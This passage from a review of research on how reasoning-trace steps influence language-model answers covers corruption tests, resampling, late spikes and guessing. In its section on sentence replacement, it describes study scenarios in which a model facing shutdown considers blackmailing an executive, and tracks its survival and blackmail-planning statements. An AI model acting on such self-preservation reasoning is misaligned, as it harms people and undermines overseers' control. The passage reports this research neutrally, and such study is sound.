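A model might follow a supplied trace more or less often than one it wrote itself. To check this, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write traces for 300 problems and kept the 147 that ended correctly. Garcia then gave these back to the model with a wrong answer line. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, close to the 63% for supplied traces. Even here, the model was reading a finished text that someone had edited.

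### Restating, selecting and calculating

Removing the answer line separates a stated answer from the reasoning only if the line does no work of its own. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, offer a way to draw this distinction. They use a language model to label how each step in a trace relates to earlier ones:

- Under support, the later step needs the earlier one for a derivation, a check or the extraction of the answer.
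- Under context, the earlier step is helpful, but the later one would stand without it.
- Under restatement, the later step repeats what the earlier one established and makes no progress.

A restatement is a step that repeats an earlier result without deriving, selecting or checking anything. In the pens trace, "The answer is 28" restates the result of the subtraction before it.

Answer extraction is different, because it selects the answer from several results. Zhou and colleagues use the problem of solving x² = 9 and reporting the positive solution. The reasoning produces 3 and −3, and a later step picks 3 because the problem asks for the positive root. Before that step, 3 is in the text but hasn't been identified as the answer. A final combination produces a number that wasn't there before, as "36 − 8 = 28" does in the pens trace. All three kinds of step tend to come late, and corrupting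 any of them may change the answer, but only the restatement repeats an answer that was already settled. The labels describe what a step contributes to the argument, and a model may still depend heavily on a step that contributes nothing.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested how much models depend on a restated number and how well they manage without the final combination. The study covers three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and uses only GSM8K problems that each model could solve. Liu supplied a trace followed by the marker that GSM8K places before a final answer, so the model had to answer immediately. In one condition, Liu kept the intermediate results correct but replaced the answer with a wrong number wherever it appeared. In another, Liu cut the trace before the answer first appeared, which removed the final combination and any restatement and left about 80% of the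 text.

| Trace given to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Cut before the answer first appears | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cut there, with a closing sentence added | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

With complete traces, Qwen and Llama answered almost every problem correctly, and Gemma, which handled the format poorly, answered about 60%. For all three models, a wrong final number reduced accuracy more than leaving the number out. Qwen answered 40% of the problems correctly from the intermediate results alone, but only 8% when the trace ended with a false number. Liu found that in about three quarters of the recovered cases, a single operation led from the last visible result to the answer. The models could sometimes combine the intermediate results without writing the step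 down, but they skipped it when there was a number to copy.

The same figures show that the last calculation matters apart from the stated answer. Qwen's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.40 when the trace stopped before the answer appeared, whereas Garcia's somewhat larger Qwen model lost almost no accuracy when only the answer line was removed. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the final calculation contributes. Still, it fits the view that a small model needs that calculation written out but doesn't need the answer restated.

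Liu also varied the words around an added wrong number while leaving the correct answer in the trace. Qwen copied the wrong number 89% of the time after "the answer is", 77% after wording such as "should be", 45% when the number stood alone and 21% after "Note:". Llama's rates, in the same order, were 88%, 85%, 26% and 34%. As in Garcia's experiments, putting the number last was not enough, and the text also had to present it as an answer.

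This copying mostly disappears in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B followed the added wrong number in about 10% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 5 to 32%. Garcia found rates of 59% and more for models of that size, but used a different test. Garcia replaced the correct answer, so the model would have had to recover it from the calculations, while Liu left it in the trace just before the wrong one. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may be able to choose the better of two stated answers but fail to reconstruct a missing one.

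Liu also reports that when the models wrote their own traces, their answers matched the last number in the trace in 96 to 97% of cases, and in 91 to 96% of the cases where the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence for copying, because a model that calculated a wrong result, wrote it last and then reported it would produce the same match. Garcia's and Liu's papers are both single-author preprints that rely largely on the same benchmark and on related models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent replications would be.

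### Interrupting the model while it writes

A model that copies its answer at the end could have computed that answer at the start and filled in the steps afterwards. To test this, Garcia had two Qwen 2.5 models generate their own traces for 200 GSM8K problems, stopped them after each step and forced an answer.

| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full trace |
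|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

After the first step, the 3B model could correctly answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer 4.1%. The uncertainty ranges reach 9% and 10%, respectively. When Garcia gave a model correct traces step by step, its accuracy also rose gradually, from 0.05 after the first step to 0.53 after the third, 0.77 after the fourth and 0.99 with the whole trace.

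These results rule out the idea that the models could usually state the correct answer to these problems before reasoning. They also show that the calculations had an effect while the models were writing, even though they looked dispensable in a finished trace that included an answer line.

These results don't show where between the second step and the end the answer became settled. The rise to 0.56 only with the full trace suggests that it settled late, but the traces differ in length. A problem that needs six calculations can't be finished at step 4, so averaging by step number obscures when each trace reached its result. Forced answers also can't detect when a model has settled on a method but still has to carry it out, as in the binary-digit problem after sentence 13. Because Garcia counted only correct answers, the test also doesn't show whether the models settled on their wrong answers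 early.

### Late dependence in wrong traces

A different kind of evidence comes from measuring which parts of a trace the model draws on, without editing the text. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, studied larger reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B. These models write a long trace and then a summary with the answer. For each token t and each earlier token k, they calculated a saliency score in every layer of the network:

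influence(t, k) = average over attention heads of |A(t, k) × ∂L(t)/∂A(t, k)|

Here A(t, k) is the attention from token t to token k, and L(t) is the negative log probability of token t, so L(t) is high when the model gave the token a low probability. The derivative measures how much L(t) would change if the attention changed slightly. Token k therefore scores highly if token t attends to it and L(t) is sensitive to that attention. Xu and colleagues scaled the scores to sum to 1 for each token t, then averaged them over whole steps.

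In a comparison of correct and wrong traces for the same questions, the summaries of correct traces still drew on several earlier steps in the deep layers, which run last. In wrong traces, the summaries drew mostly on themselves and on the last few steps. This link between strong dependence on late steps and failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model normally does its decisive reasoning at the end of a trace. It fits better with a model that has stopped using its earlier results and continues from whatever it wrote last.

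A high saliency score means that the wording of the summary is sensitive to small changes in attention to a step. But saliency is computed without intervening on the step, so it leaves open whether the answer would change if the step were missing or different. The absolute value in the formula also hides whether the step made the summary more or less likely. Xu and colleagues then intervened by shifting attention in the shallow layers back towards earlier text and carrying information from each step into the next in the deep layers. This raised accuracy in all the models they tested, which suggests that better access to earlier steps helps. However, they didn't alter the last few steps, so the experiment doesn't establish that those steps produced the wrong answers.

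## Effects when the model may reason on after a change

In Garcia's corruption tests, the model had to answer from a finished text. When it can instead keep reasoning after a change, the late steps become part of the outcome, and different steps turn out to matter.

### Planning, calculating and answering

Bogdan and colleagues applied forced answers and free continuation to the same traces. Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten that it solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, since a single sentence can have little effect on the outcome when the model always solves or always fails a problem. They used one correct and one wrong trace from each problem. Another language model labelled every sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating, recalling a fact or expressing doubt. Expressing doubt included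 backtracking, where the model reconsiders an earlier conclusion.

When the model could continue freely, planning and doubting sentences had more effect than calculating ones, the reverse of the result with forced answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems. The results differ between methods largely because the model tends to replace a missing calculation with an equivalent one. For example, once the model has started converting 66666 into decimal in the binary-digit trace, it will have to multiply 6 by 65,536 in almost any continuation. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a plan or a doubt, the model more often wrote something with a different meaning.

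The same overlap makes the low score for calculations less certain. For a calculation, perhaps only a few of the 100 continuations begin with a different sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten do. A low score may also mean only that the model seldom writes a wrong calculation at that point, not that a wrong one would be harmless.

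Sentences that set up the problem come early, at a relative position of about 0.1 on average, and have moderate to high importance under free continuation. Self-checks tend to fall in the second half and are less important. Planning, calculating and doubting sentences can occur almost anywhere. In the binary-digit trace, the sentences up to the point where the answer settles are numbered 0 to 73. Planning sentences run from 3 to 72 and calculating sentences from 6 to 63. The average sentence number is 34 for planning, 37 for calculating and 39 for doubting, so these three types differ much more in function than in position in that trace.

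Statements of the final answer come at about 0.9 and have the lowest importance of all eight types, but they make up only 0.7% of the sentences, about 20 in the data set. *Thought Branches* reports a similar result from a much larger sample, in which Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to invite the applicant for an interview. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect on the decision. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no effect, because the text before it had already determined the outcome. A corruption test would instead replace that sentence with its opposite, which the model would hardly ever have written there.

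Bogdan and colleagues left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Their results therefore don't cover the very end of a trace, where the answer line usually stands. Under free continuation, an ordinary sentence in that stretch would have almost no importance, since the answers agree before and after it, but a false sentence inserted there might still change the answer. Garcia found the largest effects in this excluded part, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

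Late sentences can still redirect a trace. In one of the wrong traces, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It reached 89 at sentence 63, having missed one 4 in the units place. At sentence 83 it proposed rechecking the hundreds place, where it had made no mistake. That sentence raised the chance of a final statement like the one at sentence 90 by 41 percentage points. But Bogdan and colleagues' method of matching sentences by meaning may not distinguish 89 from 90. The check clearly affected how the trace continued, but it may have had less influence on which number the model gave.

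### Replacing a step with one the model might have written

An altered step is usually foreign to the model's own reasoning. *Thought Branches* tests how much this matters, using scenarios in which a model has to choose an action. In one, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

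The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models, or from the same model in a different context. To get the rest, they had the model continue many times from the exact point of the intervention and kept sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

The hand-written and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero on the final decision. The sampled ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. This is partly because the model more often ignored text that didn't fit. In the blackmail scenario, it ignored 24.5% of hand-written sentences and 11.4% of sampled ones. In the whistleblowing scenario, it ignored 14.0% of hand-written sentences and 7.1% of sampled ones.

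Hand-written and sampled sentences differ less in their immediate effects than in their effects on the final decision. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 64.7% of the hand-written sentences and 67.4% of the sampled ones. Much of the difference in outcome therefore probably arises later, when the model may return to its original line of reasoning after an insertion that fits badly. Plausibility may not fully explain the difference, because a sentence written for the exact situation can also be more specific than a stock phrase with a similar meaning, and so give the model more information to reason from.

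These results suggest that corruption tests may underestimate what a step contributes. When Garcia turned a plus into a minus, the model could have discounted the altered sum because it conflicted with the question and with the correct steps after it. A mistake the model made itself might have done more damage in the same place. This could make late steps look more important than they are relative to earlier ones, since an altered answer line has no later text to contradict it. However, the altered answer lines were just as artificial as the altered sums, and the smaller models followed them anyway. So the implausibility of an edit doesn't by itself explain why the answer line had so much more weight.

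*Thought Branches* also introduces a resilience score, which measures how persistently a model rewrites a deleted idea. The researchers remove a sentence, let the model continue and look for the closest match in the new text. If they find one, they resample from there and repeat the process until the idea no longer reappears. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no influence on blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove.

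With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important for blackmail. When the researchers counted only continuations in which the removed idea never returned, planning sentences seemed more important than the other types. The content of an early step has more text in which to reappear, so ordinary resampling may underestimate early steps more than late ones. But the stricter measure tends to overestimate importance, because it selects continuations by what the model wrote after the intervention. A trace with no plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is absent. The importance of the original planning sentence probably lies between the two estimates.

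### Wrong starts

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the first step of a long trace influences the final answer most. They define the first step as everything before the model first writes "Alternatively", so it can contain a complete attempt at the problem. They collected 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and made the model answer from the first step alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when this early answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

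Question difficulty could produce this correlation, because a hard question makes both a wrong first step and a wrong final answer more likely, even if the first step has no effect on the rest. Liao and colleagues therefore excluded questions that the model always or never solved, and split the remaining 38 into three groups by success rate. The drop was 43% in the hardest group and 33% in the easiest. Differences between easy and hard questions thus don't explain the whole drop, though they may explain some of it, because difficulty still varies widely within each group. The hardest group includes every remaining question the model solved up to a third of the time.

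The early answer can also be wrong because the first step stops before the calculation is finished. The comparison then separates traces that are close to a solution from traces that have further to go, and a good final result gives little information about errors at the start.

Two further experiments change the first step directly. In one, Liao and colleagues took the written solution that follows a correct trace, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. In a second version, they also changed the result in that text by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct text to 28.5% with the altered text, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

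Because the question stays the same, its difficulty can't explain these losses. But the altered text counts as a first step only because it comes first. In the published example, it is a complete solution that finds m = 100 and n = 13 but gives their sum as 103 instead of 113. The error is in the last calculation, close to where an answer line would be. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong result can mislead a model even when the model has room to correct it. This is closer to Garcia's finding about stated answers than to a claim about early reasoning.

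The other experiment uses real openings. Liao and colleagues had the DeepSeek model write first steps for competition questions and kept those from which neither it nor a larger model recovered. This left 53 questions, each with one faulty opening of 1,355 tokens on average. They then gave eight open models the questions with and without the opening. Most models lost 3.7 to 11.4% in accuracy, or about two to six of the 53 questions. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest accuracy at 47.2%, did not lose any accuracy.

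These losses are much smaller than 40%, even though Liao and colleagues had selected openings that were hard to recover from. But the two figures measure different things. A model without the supplied opening may also start badly, so the second comparison measures the loss from a particular wrong start relative to the model's usual one. A comparison with a correct start would probably show a larger loss. The experiment is still better evidence than the 40% figure that early errors cause failures, and it suggests that stronger models can sometimes overcome such errors.

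### Errors at different positions

Jia and Mu inserted a mistake 25, 50 or 75% of the way through the trace and had the model write the rest itself. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's share of wrong answers across all three benchmarks combined. The last column includes only cases where the original trace had three or four steps left after the point of the error.

| Position of the error | Wrong answers, all cases (%) | Wrong answers, 3–4 steps remaining (%) |
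|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33.5 | 29.4 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 23.1 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 30.6 |

Across all cases, an early error led to a wrong answer about one and a half times as often as a late one. This is the reverse of Garcia's pattern, but the number of steps remaining also changes between the rows. In an eight-step trace, an error at 25% leaves six steps to write, while one at 75% leaves two. The model has more opportunities to build on the early error, and most of the correct work is already in the text by the time of the late one. Across all positions, the rate of wrong answers rose from 19.7% with one or two steps remaining to 41.0% with nine or more.

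The decline disappeared when about the same number of steps remained. Late errors did slightly more damage than early ones, and errors in the middle did the least. Jia and Mu attribute this to the mix of tasks, because many of the late cases come from BIG-Bench Hard, where 38.1% of the answers were wrong, compared with 4.8% on GSM8K. They describe the late cases as short traces, but a trace with three or four steps left should have roughly 12 to 16 steps in total if the error is at the 75% mark, and only four or five if it is at the 25% mark. The comparison therefore varies total length while holding remaining steps steady. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they have too few cases to control for position, remaining steps and difficulty together, so how much position matters by itself is still unknown.

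Difficulty makes a larger difference than position. Among 29 MMLU subjects, all with the same four-choice format, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts, while the three positions differed by only 11 points. Because Jia and Mu had used numerical errors on GSM8K and verbal errors elsewhere, they also tested both kinds on GSM8K and on a set of multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard.

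| Kind of error | Wrong answers, GSM8K (%) | Wrong answers, multistep arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Verbal | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Numerical and verbal errors both did more damage on the harder task, so the numerical form of the errors doesn't explain the low rate on GSM8K. But numerical errors did far more damage than verbal ones on the harder task. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to all their data and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. That split probably understates the effect of the kind of error, because they say the regression's multistep-arithmetic category contained only numerical errors. The regression also left out position, so the evidence that difficulty matters more than position comes from the ranges above.

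The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably somewhat too high. Two annotators checked 35 of its continuations that a program had marked as wrong and judged that 40% had reached the right answer. Jia and Mu never corrupted a step beyond the 75% mark of the trace, and the model always wrote its own ending, so their results cover errors in late reasoning but don't show what a false answer line would do.

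### Effects that pass through later steps

One could accept all of this and still argue that late steps are decisive, because early steps matter only through them. In the pens trace, the plan to subtract the broken pens changes the answer only because it leads to the subtraction. If the model then subtracted incorrectly, the answer would be wrong despite the plan.

Although that is a fair description of how the plan works, the plan still causes the effect. Suppose that Pearl's drug did not act on the disease directly, and that patients recovered only because the headaches it caused made them take aspirin. Patients given the drug would still recover more often than those who weren't, and the drug would be the reason. An experimenter who held the aspirin dose fixed would find no direct effect, but would be wrong to conclude that giving the drug made no difference.

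A late step has an effect of its own to the extent that the outcome still varies after the early one. In the pens trace, the plan raises the success rate from 0.28 to 0.92, so the remaining steps can add at most 0.08. If the model often got the subtraction wrong, the plan would raise the success rate less and the subtraction would raise it more. Both steps can therefore have large total effects, so showing that one matters doesn't rule out an effect of the other.

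Influence can also build up over so many steps that no single step, early or late, looks decisive. *Thought Branches* includes an experiment with 40 MMLU questions for which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, the researchers chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. As they copied more sentences, the share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

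A large early effect doesn't show that the model's answer was fixed early. In the binary-digit trace, sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence. The model reaches 19 at sentence 41, but it then detects a conflict with its earlier result and repeats the conversion, and its answer continues to waver. Bogdan and colleagues report that continuations all reach 19 only from points after sentence 73, about 60 sentences after the most influential one.

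## Sudden late rises in the chance of success: insight, hard calculation or guess

In the binary-digit trace, the most influential sentence comes long before the answer stops changing. In some other traces, the chance of a correct answer stays near zero until it jumps just before the end. This is better evidence of a late decision than a corruption test can provide, because the model continued freely from every earlier point, with no old answer line to copy, and nearly always reached a different answer. The jump could come from an insight, a calculation that the model usually gets wrong, or a guess that happened to be right.

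Bachmann and colleagues looked for such jumps in traces that six models generated for AIME 2024. They sampled 128 traces for each of the 30 questions, kept the correct ones and estimated the success rate at regular points along each trace. They left out questions that a model always solved, because the success rate on those can't rise.

### Why the average rises while single traces fall

A short formula shows why the average success rate never falls along correct traces, as Bachmann and colleagues proved. Suppose the rate at some point is f. The model writes step c next with probability q(c), and the rate after that step is f(c), which equals f on average. By Bayes' rule, step c appears in a share q(c) × f(c) / f of the traces that end correctly, so their average success rate after the next step is:

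sum over all steps c of (q(c) × f(c) / f) × f(c) = f + (variance of f(c)) / f

A variance can't be negative, so this average is never below f.

Suppose the success rate is 0.5, and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Out of 100 traces, 45 take the good step and end correctly, and 5 take the bad step and still end correctly. The average rate among these 50 correct traces rises to 0.82, but in 5 of them it has just fallen to 0.1. The theoretical result concerns only the average, so the falls that Bachmann and colleagues observed do not contradict it, although they describe them as going against it.

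### How often the rise comes at the end

For the statistics, Bachmann and colleagues divided each trace into 20 parts. A trace has a late spike if its success rate at the second-to-last point is below 5%. Since every trace in the sample ends correctly, the rise must then happen in roughly the last twentieth of the text. They define three other features:

- An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points from one point to the next, not counting the last two steps.
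- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, over any number of steps.
- A trace is monotone if the rate never falls by more than 10 points from one point to the next.

The table gives the share of correct AIME 2024 traces with each feature. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

| Model | Late spike (%) | Insight (%) | Tangent (%) | Monotone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
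| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 62 | 9.5 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6 | 46 | 33 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 5 | 37 | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 55 | 41 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

Late spikes are a minority everywhere, and in each family the larger model has fewer. Bachmann and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models have fewer than other models, but the evidence is weaker, since Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, has more than either Llama model.

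Late spikes occurred in only 0.9 to 1.8% of correct traces on MATH-500, where the questions are easier, and in at most 0.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, the share was 19% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 17.6% for Llama 3.1-8B. These two figures aren't comparable with the others because Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold for GPQA-Diamond from 5% to 25%, the success rate of random guessing.

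Some of these differences follow from accuracy alone. If the success rate at the second-to-last point is below 5%, fewer than one in twenty such traces should end correctly. If a model gets 750 of 1,000 attempts right, at most about 263 attempts can have been below that threshold, and about 13 of them would succeed, which is less than 2% of the correct traces. If a model gets only 100 right, there could be up to 47 late spikes, almost half of the correct traces. A model that solves most problems therefore can't have many late spikes, and the 0% for Qwen3-32B is weak evidence of how it behaves on problems that are hard for it.

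The last twentieth also varies greatly in length from trace to trace. In one published Qwen2.5 trace of roughly 600 tokens, it is about 30 tokens, enough for a sentence. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens, and the last twentieth of a trace that long would be 1,600 tokens, enough for several paragraphs of reasoning.

### Insights and hard calculations

Bachmann and colleagues follow one trace by Qwen2.5-7B in detail, using 256 continuations per point. The problem asks for the minimum of a quantity that depends on the sides of a box. The success rate changes in five stages:

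1. The model expresses a radius in terms of the sides and sets up the minimisation, and the rate rises steadily.
2. It tries the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The inequality is valid, but the bound it gives lies below the true minimum. This is a tangent, and the rate drops sharply.
3. It notices that the problem is symmetric and that two of the sides can be equal. This insight raises the rate again.
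4. It finds a root of the resulting cubic equation, a second insight.
5. It does some simple arithmetic, and the rate makes its final jump.

The last stage puzzled Bachmann and colleagues because the model had reliably done harder arithmetic just before. They call a sharp rise at a seemingly trivial step a reasoning jump. This jump comes late, but earlier insights had already raised the success rate, so the trace doesn't fit the pattern of a late spike.

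In another trace, a small Qwen2.5 model works on a problem about Aya, who walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. At s kilometres per hour the outing takes 4 hours, and at s + 2 it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes, including a stop of the same length both times. The model has to find how long the outing takes at s + ½. It sets up two equations and finds that s is 2.5, but this raises the success rate only slightly. Most of the rise occurs in the remaining steps, where the model usually fails even though they look easier. Walking 9 kilometres at 2.5 kilometres per hour takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for the stop, so at 3 kilometres per hour the outing takes 204 minutes.

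The late rise in Aya's problem depends on the earlier reasoning, because the model needs s to calculate the length of the stop. If the success rate had been below 5% before that calculation, the trace would have counted as a late spike even though it contained no guess.

Even a word with no mathematical content can produce a jump. In a third problem, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. His list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. Each element a contributes 2^(a − 1) sets, so the binary form of 2,024 gives the elements of A, which are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 and add up to 55. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rises when it recognises the role of the binary form, and again at the word "corresponding", which makes it write down what it has already worked out. Without that word,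 the model tends to continue with unnecessary calculations and get the elements wrong.

Other models can also use such insights. When given the beginning of a trace by Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-0.6B solved AIME 2025 questions that it had previously failed. As little as a fifth of the stronger model's trace could be enough for a clear improvement. So even on hard problems, part of what leads to success can appear early in the trace.

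### Lucky guesses

In one published guess, by contrast, Qwen3-0.6B writes a long passage that seems relevant but leaves the success rate flat. It then gives the correct answer, adding that the number seems likely even though its reasoning doesn't support it. In a similar trace, Qwen2.5-1.5B answers 80 after unrelated calculations. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the models rely on which answers are typical of competition questions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right one time in a thousand, and a model that favours typical answers could do better.

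Bachmann and colleagues attribute late spikes almost entirely to guessing. They base this on reading traces, but don't report how many they read or what share contained a guess. Their appendix uses "guess" as another name for a late spike, although the definition refers only to the success rate and would also cover a hard calculation at the end. The 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B is therefore better understood as the share of correct traces whose chance of success stayed low until near the end, and an unknown share of those were guesses.

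A faint memory of the answer could produce the same pattern, since a model that occasionally recalls an answer would also give it without a derivation. The AIME 2024 questions were public before the Qwen2.5 models came out. Bachmann and colleagues also found late spikes on AIME 2025, where memory is a less likely explanation because the contest took place after the models' release.

Guesses matter most for a common benchmark score called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a chance g of guessing the answer in each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

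1 − (1 − g)^k

If the chance g of guessing the right answer is 1%, the chance of at least one correct guess in 128 attempts is 72%, so a model could appear able to solve most problems while guessing at all of them. Bachmann and colleagues corrected the AIME 2025 scores of the two Qwen2.5 models for traces with late spikes and concluded that pass@k can be very inflated. Their correction probably lowers the scores somewhat too much, because it also penalises traces in which the model completed a difficult last calculation.

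Guessing also affects how researchers interpret reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that this training promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses, contrary to the hypothesis that it only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. If they are right, pass@k will understate the benefit of training, because it counts an untrained model's lucky guesses as successes, and a trained model no longer makes those guesses.

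### Sudden and gradual climbs

Of the model's guesses, the late-spike statistic counts only the correct ones. If a guess succeeds one time in twenty, the statistic misses 19 wrong guesses for every correct one. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also examined wrong answers by measuring at each step how likely the model was to reach the answer it eventually gave.

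They tested three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with thinking mode off. They also ran the smallest model with thinking mode on, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. They used 50 continuations per step to classify how the probability changed. They call the probability high if it is confidently above 0.5, which in practice means that at least 32 of the 50 continuations agree. A climb from not high to high is sudden if a single step accounts for at least half of the total range, and gradual otherwise. The table shows how the models arrived at their wrong answers.

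| Path to a wrong answer | Thinking off, three models (%) | Thinking on, 1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High from the first step onwards | 1–3 | 12.4 |
| Gradual climb | 39–46 | 59 |
| Sudden climb | 48–56 | 24 |

The models seldom started out set on a wrong answer. With thinking off, they reached it slightly more often by a sudden climb than by a gradual one. With thinking on, gradual climbs were more than twice as common as sudden ones. Trace length may explain some of that difference, since traces with thinking often have hundreds of steps, which makes a single step less likely to cover half the climb. A sudden climb can occur anywhere in the trace, so these figures don't measure how often the decision came late.

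Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it shifts the probability of success by more than 0.1 with at least 95% certainty. In the smallest model's wrong answers, statements of the final answer were consequential more often than any other type of step, with thinking on or off. They take this to mean that, without thinking, the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end. This is compatible with the negligible effect of such a statement in *Thought Branches*, where the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

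A sudden rise can also come from a real correction. In one geometry problem, the model writes that its error may lie in the coordinates of point A. It then finds a wrong sign there, and the chance of reaching its correct final answer rises from about 52% to 94%. An earlier, similarly worded sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup has no effect.

### Problems that are solved from the start

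For many problems, the success rate has little room to rise. Du and colleagues found that it was high at every step in 25% of the traces from the smallest model and 39% of those from the largest. Turning on thinking raised the smallest model's share from 24% to 61%. They conclude that larger size and thinking help mainly because the model in effect solves more problems before the response begins.

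The increase from thinking is probably smaller than it looks, because Du and colleagues dropped traces with more than 600 steps to save computation, and very long traces are likely to come from hard problems. This left 81% of the responses. But even if none of the dropped traces had a high rate throughout, the share of all traces that did would still be about 49%, twice the figure without thinking.

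"In effect solved" means only that the model will probably succeed. It may still have to write out the calculations, as Garcia's models did on easier problems.

A prompt can also fix the model's answer in advance without providing a solution. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. With the question alone, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and the share of responses with a consequential step fell to 15%.

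### Late decisions without reasons

Insights are hard to tell from guesses by reading alone. Du and colleagues trained language models to find consequential steps from the text. Of the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55 to 60% were consequential in wrong answers but only 8 to 16% in correct ones. Part of the gap may arise because statements of a wrong final answer are easy to recognise. Checking whether a number follows from the calculations before it is easier, so Bachmann and colleagues may well have correctly identified the guesses they published. Replacing the earlier reasoning with unrelated text would be a more direct test. A guess should remain about as likely, while the answer to Aya's problem should become much rarer.

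The success rate can't distinguish an insight from a hard calculation or a lucky guess, because it rises for any text that leads to the right answer. Bachmann and colleagues built traces by sampling several possible continuations and keeping the one with the highest success rate. They note that with unlimited candidates, this search could pick a lucky guess.

A low success rate also does not show what the model would otherwise have answered. Its continuations might have been spread over many numbers, or they might all have reached the same wrong answer, which the last step then changed. In both cases, the model did not settle on its final answer until the end. A lucky guess is therefore a real late decision, and it is correct to infer this from the last step's influence, even though the guess is not based on any of the earlier reasoning.

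## What it means for a model to commit to an answer

Researchers use several tests to date a model's decision, and these tests can give different results for the same trace, so a guess in the last line may count as a late decision under one test but not another. The table below shows an invented trace with eight steps. An experimenter forces the model to answer from the question alone (cut 0) and again after each step. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer in that row, with the remaining probability spread over other answers.

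| Cut | Forced answer | Confidence | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | A | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 3 | A | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 4 | B | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 5 | B | 0.92 | +0.30 |
| 6 | B | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| 7 | B | 0.97 | +0.04 |
| 8 | B | 0.99 | +0.02 |

Suppose also that the share of free continuations ending in B first passes 98% at cut 7. Depending on the test, the model commits to B at cut 2, 4, 5 or 7. Researchers could therefore report that it committed as early as a quarter of the way through the trace or as late as seven eighths.

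### Four tests on the same trace

The forced answer is B for the first time at cut 2. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, date commitment in this way, with the correct answer as the target:

commitment point = first step after which the forced answer is correct

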